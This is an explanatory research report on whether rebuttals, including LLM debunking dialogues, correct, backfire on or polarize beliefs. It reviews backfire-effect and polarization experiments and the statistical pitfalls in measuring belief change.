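# Do AI-generated rebuttals change minds, and which way?

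## What a rebuttal can do to a belief, and how experiments measure it

A rebuttal is an argument or a piece of evidence directed against something a person believes or is considering. Examples include a newspaper fact-check and a doctor's answer to a patient who thinks vaccines cause autism. Psychologists and political scientists have long tested what rebuttals do, mostly with short written corrections, and for years they disagreed about whether people accept them. A well-known 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler suggested that a correction can strengthen the mistaken belief.

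A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation and write arguments on request. Fitting a rebuttal to one person's stated reasons takes an expert hours but takes an LLM almost no time. An LLM can also draw on a wider range of evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) point out in *Just the Facts* that any human debunker knows only a small fraction of the evidence relevant to the conspiracy theories people might name. But LLMs also make falsehoods easier to produce. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write misleading articles and found that checking them with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing them.

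Since 2024, researchers have run debunking dialogues, in which people argue with an LLM about a false belief they hold, with thousands of participants. Some AI safety researchers also want to use rebuttal to supervise AI systems, through debates in which two of them argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

A rebuttal can change a person's factual beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and it can change one without changing the others. A factual belief, such as "Violent crime in the United States has risen since 1991", can be right or wrong. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a policy, a person or a group, such as liking a candidate who talks about crime. Behaviour is what people do, such as voting, donating or getting vaccinated.

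In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues gave people a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime during the 2016 US presidential campaign. For some people, the article included official statistics showing a long fall in crime. Participants then rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a bigger increase. Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 without the statistics and 3.31 with them, a large shift, but their opinion of Trump did not measurably change. In a second experiment, on a claim about jobs that Trump made in a televised debate, a fact-check again made beliefs more accurate but had not changed voting intentions five days later.

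An AI's effect on attitudes also does not reliably predict its effect on actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that most improved people's opinion of the petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Instructing the model to supply information about the issue was the most effective approach for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) similarly found that people who talked with an LLM ranked the impact of climate actions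 more accurately than a comparison group and reported stronger intentions to act, but the gain in accuracy did not explain the stronger intentions.

Experiments can measure real behaviour, and AI can change it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a model competing with professional canvassers persuaded 6.0 percentage points more of the people it talked to to give to charity. But a drop in belief is weak evidence of how people will act.

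### The possible outcomes

A rebuttal corrects a belief when it moves the belief toward what the evidence supports, measured against a comparison group. It backfires when people end up believing the rebutted claim more strongly than they would have without the rebuttal. A rebuttal can also change nothing, but this is hard to establish because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

Polarization needs at least two groups. Suppose believers rate a claim at 80 out of 100 and doubters rate it at 30, and both read the same evidence. If the believers rise to 85 and the doubters fall to 20, the groups have polarized, because the gap has grown from 50 points to 65. If both fall by ten points, the gap is still 50. Researchers call this parallel updating, and it is easy to mistake for stubbornness because the two sides disagree as much as before. Affective polarization is growing dislike of the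 people on the other side, whatever happens to beliefs, so someone might accept every correction from an opponent and still like that person less.

These outcomes need separate measurements. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) gives the example of "bullshit", philosophers' term for talk with no regard for truth, which may polarize people without changing their factual beliefs much.

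In this report, "exhaustion" refers to three effects of many rebuttals. People may begin to doubt true claims along with false ones. They may come to hold all their opinions less firmly. Or they may refuse to engage, by closing the window, skipping the article or changing the subject. Refusal is the hardest to detect in an experiment, because a person who leaves gives no second rating.

A study that asks only about false claims cannot detect whether an intervention also makes people doubt true ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore recommend measuring discernment, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false claims. Suppose a warning about fake news lowers belief in false headlines from 60 to 50 and belief in true headlines from 70 to 60. The warning appears to work if only the false headlines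 are measured, but discernment stays at 10, so people have not become better at telling true from false. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. In the United States, where the researchers asked again a week later, both effects had disappeared.

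### How far should a belief move?

Probability theory offers a benchmark. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A person who is 80% sure of a claim puts the odds that it is true at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Suppose the person then sees evidence that is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the ratio in brackets is one half. The odds fall to 2 to 1, and confidence falls to two thirds, or 67%.

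So a reasonable listener can hear a decent rebuttal and still think the claim is probably true. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring confidence to 50%, and a third to 33%. The size of the drop also depends on the starting point. Someone who is 98% sure has odds of 49 to 1, and the same evidence lowers their confidence only to 96%. This listener has halved the odds just as the 80% believer did, though a two-point change can look like a closed mind. A doubter at 20% who halves the odds ends at 11%. The 80% believer and the doubter have updated in the same direction and by the same factor, and the gap between them has narrowed from 60 points to 56.

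A rebuttal's effect depends on the ratio, which comes from the listener's own assumptions. A person who suspects a government cover-up may expect an official denial whether or not the cover-up happened. The ratio is then 1, and the denial changes nothing. If the person thinks a guilty government is twice as likely to issue a denial as an innocent one, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and confidence rises from 80% to 89%. The denial has backfired, but the person has reasoned correctly from their assumption about governments. Backfire alone would therefore not prove that people are irrational. Accepting a correction is not proof of rationality either, since a listener may give way to a fluent speaker whose evidence is poor.

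### Isolating the effect

In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their reasons. An LLM condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated it on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They then talked with an AI that argued against the theory and rated the statement again.

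The change between a person's first and second ratings doesn't reliably measure a rebuttal's effect, because ratings vary even without a rebuttal. Suppose that people asked about a claim on different days answer 60 half the time and 80 half the time, for an average of 70. If a researcher who wants firm believers admits only those who answer 80, half of them will answer 60 the next time, and the group's average will fall from 80 to 70 without any rebuttal. This is called regression to the mean, and it can distort any study that selects people for extreme answers. Among people selected for low ratings, the average tends to rise. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, used simulated ratings to show how this drift can create an apparent backfire among low believers even when the correction lowers belief.

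The remedy is a comparison group. Researchers let chance decide who receives the rebuttal, which is what random assignment means, so that the two groups differ at the start only by luck. Whatever drift affects one group should then affect the other. Here are invented results for 200 people:

| | Average before | Average after | Change | People whose rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal (100 people) | 80 | 64 | −16 | 12 |
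| Unrelated chat (100 people) | 80 | 74 | −6 | 20 |

The rebuttal group fell by 16 points, but 6 of those would have gone anyway. The effect is 10. In practice researchers usually refine the subtraction by comparing people who started at the same level, fitting an equation of this form:

rating after = a + b × (1 for the rebuttal group, 0 for the other) + c × rating before

The number b is the estimated effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes this as its main analysis. In the real data of Costello and colleagues, drift was small. Belief fell by 1.4 points after a chat about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system, compared with 14.6 points after the debunking dialogue. Because earlier studies had found so little drift, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) left out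 the unrelated chat and compared an LLM arguing for a theory with one arguing against it. That design directly measures the difference between the two LLMs' effects, but it relies on the earlier studies to estimate how far each LLM moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

The last column of the table shows that 12 people in the rebuttal group believed the claim more strongly afterwards, compared with 20 in the group that heard no rebuttal. A headline could truthfully report that the rebuttal "backfired for 12%" while omitting that comparison. Real ratings show the same pattern. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022), people rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. In the first experiment, an average of 12.65% of people raised their rating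 by two points or more after a correction, compared with 24.03% without one. The groups in that experiment took part at different times, which is a weaker design than random assignment, but a second experiment with random assignment also found that such increases were more common without a correction.

Chance affects the results of even a well-designed study, and a confidence interval expresses how much. If individual changes in the invented study have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval around the 10-point effect runs from about 4.5 to 15.5. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between 8.2 and 11.8. Wide intervals are a particular problem for claims of "no difference". When Costello and colleagues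 compared variants of their dialogue, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the original effect.

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they cannot search afterwards for a result that looks significant by chance. If a rebuttal truly backfires in none of 20 independent subgroups, a researcher who tests them all still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

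Dropouts can also distort the result, because if people who hate the rebuttal leave halfway through, those who stay will make it look more persuasive than it is. In the second experiment of Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people dropped out of the debunking dialogue and 2.4% dropped out of the unrelated chat. Counting every dropout as unmoved still left an effect of 12.5 points. A harder problem is that participants who read a rebuttal may guess the study's purpose and lower their ratings to please the researcher, while control participants who chat about cats have no such hint.

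Measuring beliefs again later shows whether an effect lasts. The design of the study *Correcting vaccine misinformation* is a good model. The researchers measured beliefs before the correction, straight after it and a week later, used several questions for each belief to reduce random variation in the results, and included a group that saw no correction.

### Points, percentages and d

The invented results above can be reported accurately in several ways. The effect is 10 scale points, or 12.5% of the starting belief of 80. Someone who ignores the comparison group can report a fall of 16 points, or 20%. Because the scale runs from 0 to 100, readers can easily mistake "a 20% reduction" for a drop of 20 points, which would put the group at 60 instead of 64.

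The standardised effect, d, is the difference between groups divided by the spread of the ratings, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. If the first ratings in the invented study have a standard deviation of 20, d is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If the standard deviation were 10, the same 10 points would give a d of 1.0. Some research on conspiracy theories includes only people who rate their theory at 50 or above, which removes half the scale and narrows the spread, so the same change in points gives a larger d.

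The choice of standard deviation can change the effect size calculated from a single study. In the first experiment of Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard dialogue. The standard deviation rose from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 after it, because some people's beliefs changed a lot and others' hardly at all. Dividing the fall by the average of the two standard deviations gives the reported d of 0.54. Dividing it by the first alone would give 0.70.

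## The backfire effect and its failed replications

The worry that corrections backfire goes back largely to Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), which reports online experiments from 2005 and 2006 with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Earlier researchers had usually given people the facts outright. Nyhan and Reifler put the facts in mock news articles, next to the politicians' claims they contradicted, because people usually come across corrections that way.

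### The Iraq weapons experiment

In autumn 2005, 130 students read an article styled as an Associated Press report of a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists, which could leave a reader thinking that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. For a randomly chosen group of the students, the article then described the Duelfer Report, a CIA document which concluded that Iraq had neither stockpiles of these weapons nor a programme to make them. All the students then rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that Iraq had the weapons and the programme, but Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons right before US forces arrived.

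Across all 130 students, the correction made no significant difference. The backfire appeared when Nyhan and Reifler let the effect vary with political ideology. Leaving out a term for an unrelated treatment that had no effect, their equation was:

agreement = b0 + b1 × correction + b2 × ideology + b3 × correction × ideology + b4 × political knowledge

Here "correction" is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the rest, and ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative). The estimated effect of the correction on a student is b1 + b3 × ideology. With b1 at 0.24 and b3 at 0.36, a very liberal student's agreement falls by 0.84 points and a very conservative student's rises by 1.32. The equation forces the effect to change by the same amount with each point of ideology, so the estimate for very conservative students depends partly on how liberals answered.

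The raw percentages for this experiment, and for a later one on tax cuts, look dramatic:

| Share agreeing with the false claim | Without correction | With correction | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq weapons, conservatives | 32% | 64% | 33 |
| Iraq weapons, everyone else | 22% | 13% | 97 |
| Tax cuts, conservatives | 36% | 67% | 60 |
| Tax cuts, everyone else | 31% | 28% | 136 |

The Iraq result is based on 33 students. If about half of them read the correction, each percentage comes from roughly 16 students, and one student's answer changes it by six points. A rough 95% confidence interval around the 32-point rise runs from about 0 to 64.

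Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in spring 2006 with a new group of students, and this time the correction worked on conservatives. The same calculation gives a fall of 0.93 points for a very conservative student. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, or that conservatives cared less about Iraq than they had a few months earlier. Among students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, the correction did not work on conservatives, but only eight students in that group were right of centre.

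They had also changed the wording, which may matter. The 2005 correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his known stockpiles, and students then rated a statement that he had managed to "hide or destroy" his weapons. A hurried reader could take the correction as support for the statement. The 2006 version dropped both phrases. But ambiguity can't fully explain the 2005 result, because liberals read the same words and moved the other way.

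The tax experiment, also from 2006, concerned Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue. The correction was that revenue had fallen for three years after the first cut. With 60 conservatives, the rough interval around their 31-point rise runs from 7 to 55 points, so this is firmer evidence of backfire than the better-known Iraq result. An experiment on the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, a mistake more common among liberals, produced no backfire. The correction persuaded centrists and conservatives but left liberals' views about the same. Another experiment, on a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, found no significant effects and was reported in a footnote. Attributing the articles to Fox News rather than the *New York Times* made no difference to any of the 2006 results.

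Nyhan and Reifler proposed that a conservative who reads an unwelcome correction thinks of reasons why it must be wrong, and may end up with more reasons in mind for the original belief than before. They did not measure these silent arguments. They concluded only that corrections can fail and sometimes backfire in the group most inclined to hold the belief. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, complains that journalists turned two results out of five into a general law that facts make people more wrong.

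### The flu vaccine study

*Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) used a nationally representative survey of 1,000 US adults from October 2012 to test a correction of the myth that the flu vaccine can give you the flu. In the survey, 43% of respondents called the myth somewhat or very accurate. One randomly chosen group read text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explaining that the vaccine cannot give you the flu, another read about the dangers of flu, and a third read nothing.

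The correction reduced belief in the myth. Among people with little concern about vaccine side effects, acceptance fell from 39% to 27%. Among the 24% of respondents who were very or extremely concerned, it fell from 70% to 51%, but the share who said they were likely to get a flu shot also fell, from 46% to 27%. The message about the dangers of flu changed neither beliefs nor intentions.

This is not backfire in the sense of a strengthened false belief. Nyhan and Reifler inferred that worried people who lost one reason to avoid the vaccine thought of other reasons. If so, the myth partly expressed their dislike of vaccines rather than causing it, and removing it would not make them want the vaccine. An earlier experiment on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had found the same combination among the parents who liked vaccines least. However, the fall in intentions again comes from a subgroup,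 with roughly 80 people in each of its three conditions. Nyhan and Reifler also could not check who got vaccinated, and too many worried respondents skipped the November follow-up survey for it to show whether the effect lasted.

Haglin's *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) repeated the flu experiment and did not find the effect. According to its summary, corrections made false beliefs more common in both of Nyhan and Reifler's papers, but this is true only of the 2010 paper. By 2017, "backfire" had come to mean almost any unwelcome response to a correction, which makes the later literature harder to interpret.

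### Fifty-two issues

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016), Wood and Porter tested for backfire on a far larger scale, with five experiments, more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues. Participants read misleading statements by politicians from both main US parties, with or without a correction, and rated their agreement with the false claim. Wood and Porter found no issue on which a correction backfired.

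Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that he and Wood chose the issues expecting to find backfire. They ran experiments at the height of the 2016 presidential primaries and picked the most controversial politicians and statements they could. They even corrected claims that politicians had only hinted at, because they thought supporters would find such corrections especially unfair.

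A draft that circulated in 2016 reported one exception, the Iraq weapons item, but the backfire disappeared when the question was reworded. A single exception would have been weak evidence of backfire anyway, because if corrections had no effect on any of the 52 issues, chance alone would produce about one significant result in that direction.

Ideology affected how far corrections moved people, but not in which direction. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved liberals' beliefs on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. On the remaining issues, the corrections either failed or had effects too small for the experiments to detect. Most participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These workers may read more attentively than someone scrolling past a fact-check and care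 less about winning the argument.

The two teams then worked together on the Trump fact-checks of 2016, in which Trump's supporters accepted official statistics without changing their opinion of him. Nyhan and colleagues designed the crime experiment to make backfire more likely. If backfire comes from arguing against a correction, people should be more prone to it when they are given counterarguments. So some participants who saw the FBI's crime figures also read a real reply from Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman, who disputed them. Others also read his suggestion that the FBI was untrustworthy because it had not recommended charging Hillary Clinton over her emails.

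Manafort's replies weakened the correction but did not reverse it. The fact-check alone lowered Trump supporters' ratings by 0.86 points on the five-point scale. The drop was 0.55 points when Manafort's denial was added, and 0.52 when his attack on the FBI was added as well. The fact-check also made them trust the evidence less. Their rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale, even though their beliefs had moved toward those statistics. So people can trust a source less and still learn from it, and a researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the fact-check failed.

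The experiment on jobs came closer to the conditions of a real campaign. Participants watched a presidential debate between Trump and Clinton and answered questions as soon as it ended. The fact-check lowered false beliefs about unemployment by 0.54 points on a five-point scale among Trump's supporters and by 0.34 among Clinton's. Trump's supporters had more reason to resist the correction but moved further, though the difference was not statistically significant.

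*Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) also found no backfire. In its experiment, even openly partisan fact-checkers lowered belief in political misinformation, and they lowered it most when the misinformation suited the reader's own politics. Swire-Thompson and colleagues list about ten papers that failed to find or reproduce this kind of backfire, including one by Guess and Coppock on whether unwelcome evidence pushes people's views further apart.

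### Does repeating a myth spread it?

All these experiments concern worldview backfire, in which people defend a belief because a correction threatens their politics or identity. Psychologists have also proposed a familiarity backfire effect, which could affect even people with no stake in the claim. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), and a correction usually has to repeat the myth. If readers later forget the word "false" and remember only that the claim sounds familiar, the correction will have helped to spread it.

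Writers most often cite an unpublished 2007 experiment by Ian Skurnik and colleagues as evidence for this. People read a CDC flyer that labelled claims about the flu vaccine as myths or facts. According to an account that Collins quotes in *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, some of them said half an hour later that the side effects really were worse than the flu, because they had seen it on the flyer. Readers of the flyer also thought less of vaccines than people who had not seen it. Many communicators concluded that they should avoid repeating myths, but researchers who tried similar flyers did not reliably get the same result.

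Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala's *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017) also found that setting vaccine myths beside facts increased false beliefs relative to a control group. Ecker and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*. No version of the correction raised belief in the myths, either immediately or after a delay, compared with the control group or with participants' own earlier ratings.

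In the experiments of Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who saw false claims without a correction believed them slightly more three weeks later (d = 0.22 in one experiment and 0.25 in the other). Because repetition had raised belief in this comparison group, using it could hide a familiarity backfire among people who read corrections. The researchers therefore also compared corrected people after three weeks with uncorrected people seeing the claims for the first time. The corrected group still believed the false claims much less (d of about 1.2 in both experiments). Only one of the 21 claims, that the British yeast spread Marmite is made mainly from meat, showed the opposite pattern, and only in one experiment. That result disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of claims tested.

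Repeating a myth to rebut it generally seems safe. It may still backfire when the audience has never heard the myth, because the correction is then what makes the myth familiar. Ecker and colleagues found a small backfire effect of this kind in one experiment but generally not in the others.

### How unreliable questions produce apparent backfire

Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspected that some researchers may have found backfire when most did not because the questions were unreliable. A question's reliability is how consistently people answer it when nothing has happened to change their minds. For each of the 21 claims, they measured this by correlating the first ratings of people who saw no corrections with the same people's ratings three weeks later. A correlation near 1 would mean that people kept their places relative to one another, and one near 0 would mean that their second ratings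 had little to do with their first.

Next they looked at the people who did see corrections and calculated, for each claim, the share whose rating rose by at least two points on the 0 to 10 scale. They called this the claim's backfire rate. It ranged from about 5% to 32% in the first experiment and from 3% to 34% in the second. Claims with less reliable ratings had much higher backfire rates. The correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation between claims.

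Random error in people's answers can make their belief appear to rise after a correction that lowered it. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's real belief by one point, but each answer also contains a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a point, almost nobody's rating will rise by two points or more. If the standard deviation is two points, about 14% of people's ratings will rise that much, compared with 24% without a correction. The assumptions are invented, but the resulting shares are close to the real ones in the first experiment, about 13% with a correction and 24% without.

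The explanations based on worldview had much less support. Claims that people considered important, to themselves or to society, were no more prone to backfire than other claims, and neither were claims they believed strongly. In the second experiment, weakly believed claims had higher backfire rates, as one would expect if low ratings were drifting back up. Unfamiliar claims also had higher rates, which fits the familiarity theory, but people answered questions about them less consistently. Once the researchers accounted for reliability, novelty explained nothing further in the first experiment and about 7% of the variation in the second.

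An earlier review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer had found signs of the same problem. It covered 31 studies with 72 measures of belief, half of which used a single question. Single questions are usually less reliable than averages over several, and they produced 81% of the reported backfires.

Even a well-written question can have low reliability, since people who have never thought about Marmite may have no settled belief to report. Noise also explains backfire in individuals better than backfire in group averages. It inflates the share of individuals whose ratings rise, but in an experiment like Nyhan and Reifler's, where people are randomly assigned to read the correction or not, it does not push the average up or down. It does make the estimate vary more from one study to the next. With a single question and 33 conservatives, a large swing toward backfire in 2005 and away from it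 in 2006 is not very surprising.

### A 2026 report of 39% backfire

Claims of backfire still appear. In *When Truth Misleads*, Müller and Holzinger (2026) report a "backfire rate" of 39.3% for traditional fact-checks and 13.6% for their alternative, phase-aware coherence analysis, which shows how a claim fits with the beliefs of several communities instead of giving a verdict. They argue that official corrections can harden the beliefs of people who do not share the fact-checker's standards of evidence.

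The participants were 45 Austrian university students, who were sorted by trust in institutions and then randomly assigned to one of the two treatments or to a control group that received neither. The students rated three claims from 0 to 10 before and after. The backfire rate is the share of ratings that moved away from the truth by any amount.

| | Ratings | Average change toward the truth | Standard deviation | Moved away from the truth |
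|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional fact-check | 56 | −0.39 | 2.10 | 39.3% |
| Coherence analysis | 44 | 0.00 | 1.18 | 13.6% |
| No treatment | 58 | −0.14 | 1.19 | 25.9% |

The last row shows that a quarter of ratings "backfired" even without any correction, so the headline figure can't be attributed entirely to the fact-checks. The rate for traditional fact-checks was 13.4 percentage points higher, a difference of seven or eight ratings. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 30 points, even when every rating is treated as coming from a different person, which overstates the certainty. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly either (p = 0.44). The table also has an unexplained total of 158 ratings, although 45 people judging three claims can supply at most 135.

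The low backfire rate for coherence analysis is also weak evidence in its favor, because a treatment that everyone ignored would have a rate close to zero. Coherence analysis moved people by exactly zero on average, and the small standard deviation means that few moved far in either direction. On the one false claim of the three, about 5G and health, traditional fact-checks moved ratings a full point toward the truth, while coherence analysis moved them slightly away.

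The other two claims were true, so "backfire" on those meant doubting something correct. That is a real harm, but a different one from holding on to a myth. It can also easily arise by chance, because someone who already rates a true claim 10 out of 10 can only move down. This may be why traditional fact-checks did worst among the students who trusted institutions most. Müller and Holzinger's theory predicts the greatest harm among students who distrust institutions, but the average change in that group was zero, and it had only five students across three conditions.

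Ratings of a true claim about mRNA vaccines and DNA fell by 1.42 points after a traditional fact-check and by only 0.20 in the control group. With about 20 ratings in each group, that gap is larger than chance would usually produce in a single comparison. It could be a sign that official messages about vaccines do harm, or one stray result among many comparisons. A larger study with several questions about the same belief could distinguish between these explanations.

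### Partial and temporary corrections

Myths survive even though backfire is rare, partly because corrections usually remove only some of a myth's influence. Psychologists call the remainder the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on misinformation after they have read, and even accepted, its correction. Suppose people who never heard a rumour rate it at 20 out of 100, people who heard it rate it at 60, and people who heard it and then a correction rate it at 35. The correction has removed 25 of the rumour's 40 points, and the other 15 are its continued influence. The correction would have backfired only if the last group's rating were above 60.

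In Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis of 65 studies, which Müller and Holzinger cite, the average effect of corrections was a correlation of 0.35. For groups of equal size, that is a d of about 0.75, meaning that the average person who reads a correction ends up with more accurate beliefs than about 77% of those who don't. This average probably overstates how well corrections work in politics. Nyhan notes that the effects are smaller for real political issues, and that journals' preference for positive results may have inflated them. Even when a correction has a large effect, many people can still believe the myth. In the flu study, half of the worried group still accepted it after reading that it was false.

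The effects of corrections also fade. In April 2011 President Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the rumour that he was born abroad. Nyhan reports that belief in his US birth rose at once but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. The decay is not always so complete. Swire-Thompson and colleagues still found large effects after three weeks, and in *Factual corrections*, Porter and Wood (2024) conclude from their review that the effects are neither permanent nor entirely fleeting.

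Many people who believe a false claim never see it corrected. Nyhan cites a study of Americans' web browsing before the 2016 election, in which only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. Believers may also hear the false claim repeatedly from politicians they like. Nyhan therefore thinks it is more useful to discourage politicians from spreading falsehoods, and to get corrections to the people who need them, than to worry about backfire.

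### The remaining case for backfire

Some researchers still defend backfire as a real effect that needs special conditions. It might require a belief that is central to a person's identity, a correction that feels like an attack, and enough knowledge to argue back. Defenders can argue that most experiments never create these conditions, since a stranger's short correction of an obscure claim may not threaten anyone. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, Skeptical Science's guide for communicators, says that concern about worldview backfire has been out of proportion to the evidence, but it acknowledges reports of the effect in narrow cases, such as Republicans who receive information about measures to limit climate change.

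Experiments have left some possible causes of backfire untested. Swire-Thompson and colleagues ruled out importance and strength of belief as explanations for the differences between their 21 claims, but they did not measure how closely each claim was tied to a person's identity or how threatening the corrections felt. If a correction had a harmful effect on 2% of listeners, that effect would also be nearly impossible to see in an average that improved. And a person who deeply distrusts a source can reasonably become more confident in a claim when that source rebuts it.

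The case for the backfire effect is weak because the conditions proposed for it keep changing. Every reported worldview backfire that Swire-Thompson and colleagues know of comes from a subgroup, and the subgroup differs between studies, such as conservatives in one and people worried about side effects in another. A real effect with a known cause should appear in the same kind of person each time. The Trump experiments met several of the proposed conditions at once, since they tested committed supporters during an election, with counterarguments available from their own side. Beliefs still moved toward the evidence.

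Defenders can also object that researchers have mostly tested ordinary survey participants rather than committed believers, such as followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in the US elite. Swire-Thompson and colleagues concede this about their own experiments. But most of the studies that reported backfire also tested ordinary participants, so they cannot show that committed believers react differently.

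## Polarization: do rebuttals drive people apart?

A rebuttal can widen a disagreement without backfiring on anyone. If believers lower their rating of a claim by two points and doubters lower theirs by ten, both groups move toward the evidence, but the gap between them grows by eight points. It would be more troubling if the same evidence moved the two sides in opposite directions. The classic evidence for this is a 1979 experiment on the death penalty.

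### The death penalty experiment

For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and invited back 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each of the 48 read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

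The students first read a card giving a study's result and rated how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Next they read about the study's methods and its critics' objections, judged its quality, and wrote an essay explaining their judgement. Then they rated the change in their views again.

Both sides rated the study that agreed with them more highly. Supporters of the death penalty gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 for quality and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Lord and his colleagues concluded that social science would "frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

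The students' earlier answers fit this conclusion less well. After reading only the result of the pro-deterrence study, supporters reported moving 1.3 points toward the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points. After reading only the opposite result, both groups reported moving away from it. The two sides diverged only after they had read the details and criticisms and written their essays.

The experiment has two serious weaknesses. One is that the students estimated their own change. Someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may say they moved further against it to express how strongly they feel, even if their position hasn't changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on the death penalty when people reported their own change. But according to the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that compared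 people's stated positions before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally makes moderate views extreme. They distinguished this from people with no opinion settling on a moderate one, which can also look like polarization.

The other weakness is that the study had no comparison group, because every student read the same mixed evidence. We can't tell whether the evidence changed their views or an hour of thinking about the death penalty would have changed them anyway.

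### Parallel updating

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with the missing comparison groups. According to *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, 686 people took part. Some read one study on each side, as in the original experiment. Others read two studies that agreed, two inconclusive studies, or one inconclusive study and one that took a side.

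Among the 118 people who read the mixed evidence, the old result replicated even more strongly. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points toward the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away from it. They also showed the same bias in judging the studies.

The random comparison produced a different result. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two pro-deterrence studies believed in deterrence about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two studies against it. Compared with the two inconclusive studies, the mixed evidence raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. If mixed evidence polarized people, it should have lowered belief among opponents. So people can rate a study as poor and still learn from it, just as Trump's supporters trusted the FBI's crime figures less while moving their beliefs toward them.

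Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments. In one, 1,169 people watched pairs of videos about the minimum wage. Compared with a pair that gave both sides, two videos in favour of an increase raised the minimum wage people wanted by $1.40 among those who already favoured a high one and by $0.60 among those who did not. Two videos against an increase lowered it by $1.70 and $0.70 respectively. In the other experiment, they surveyed 2,122 Americans on gun control about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The evidence barely changed anyone's views, but supporters of stricter laws became somewhat less supportive when they read that such laws do not work.

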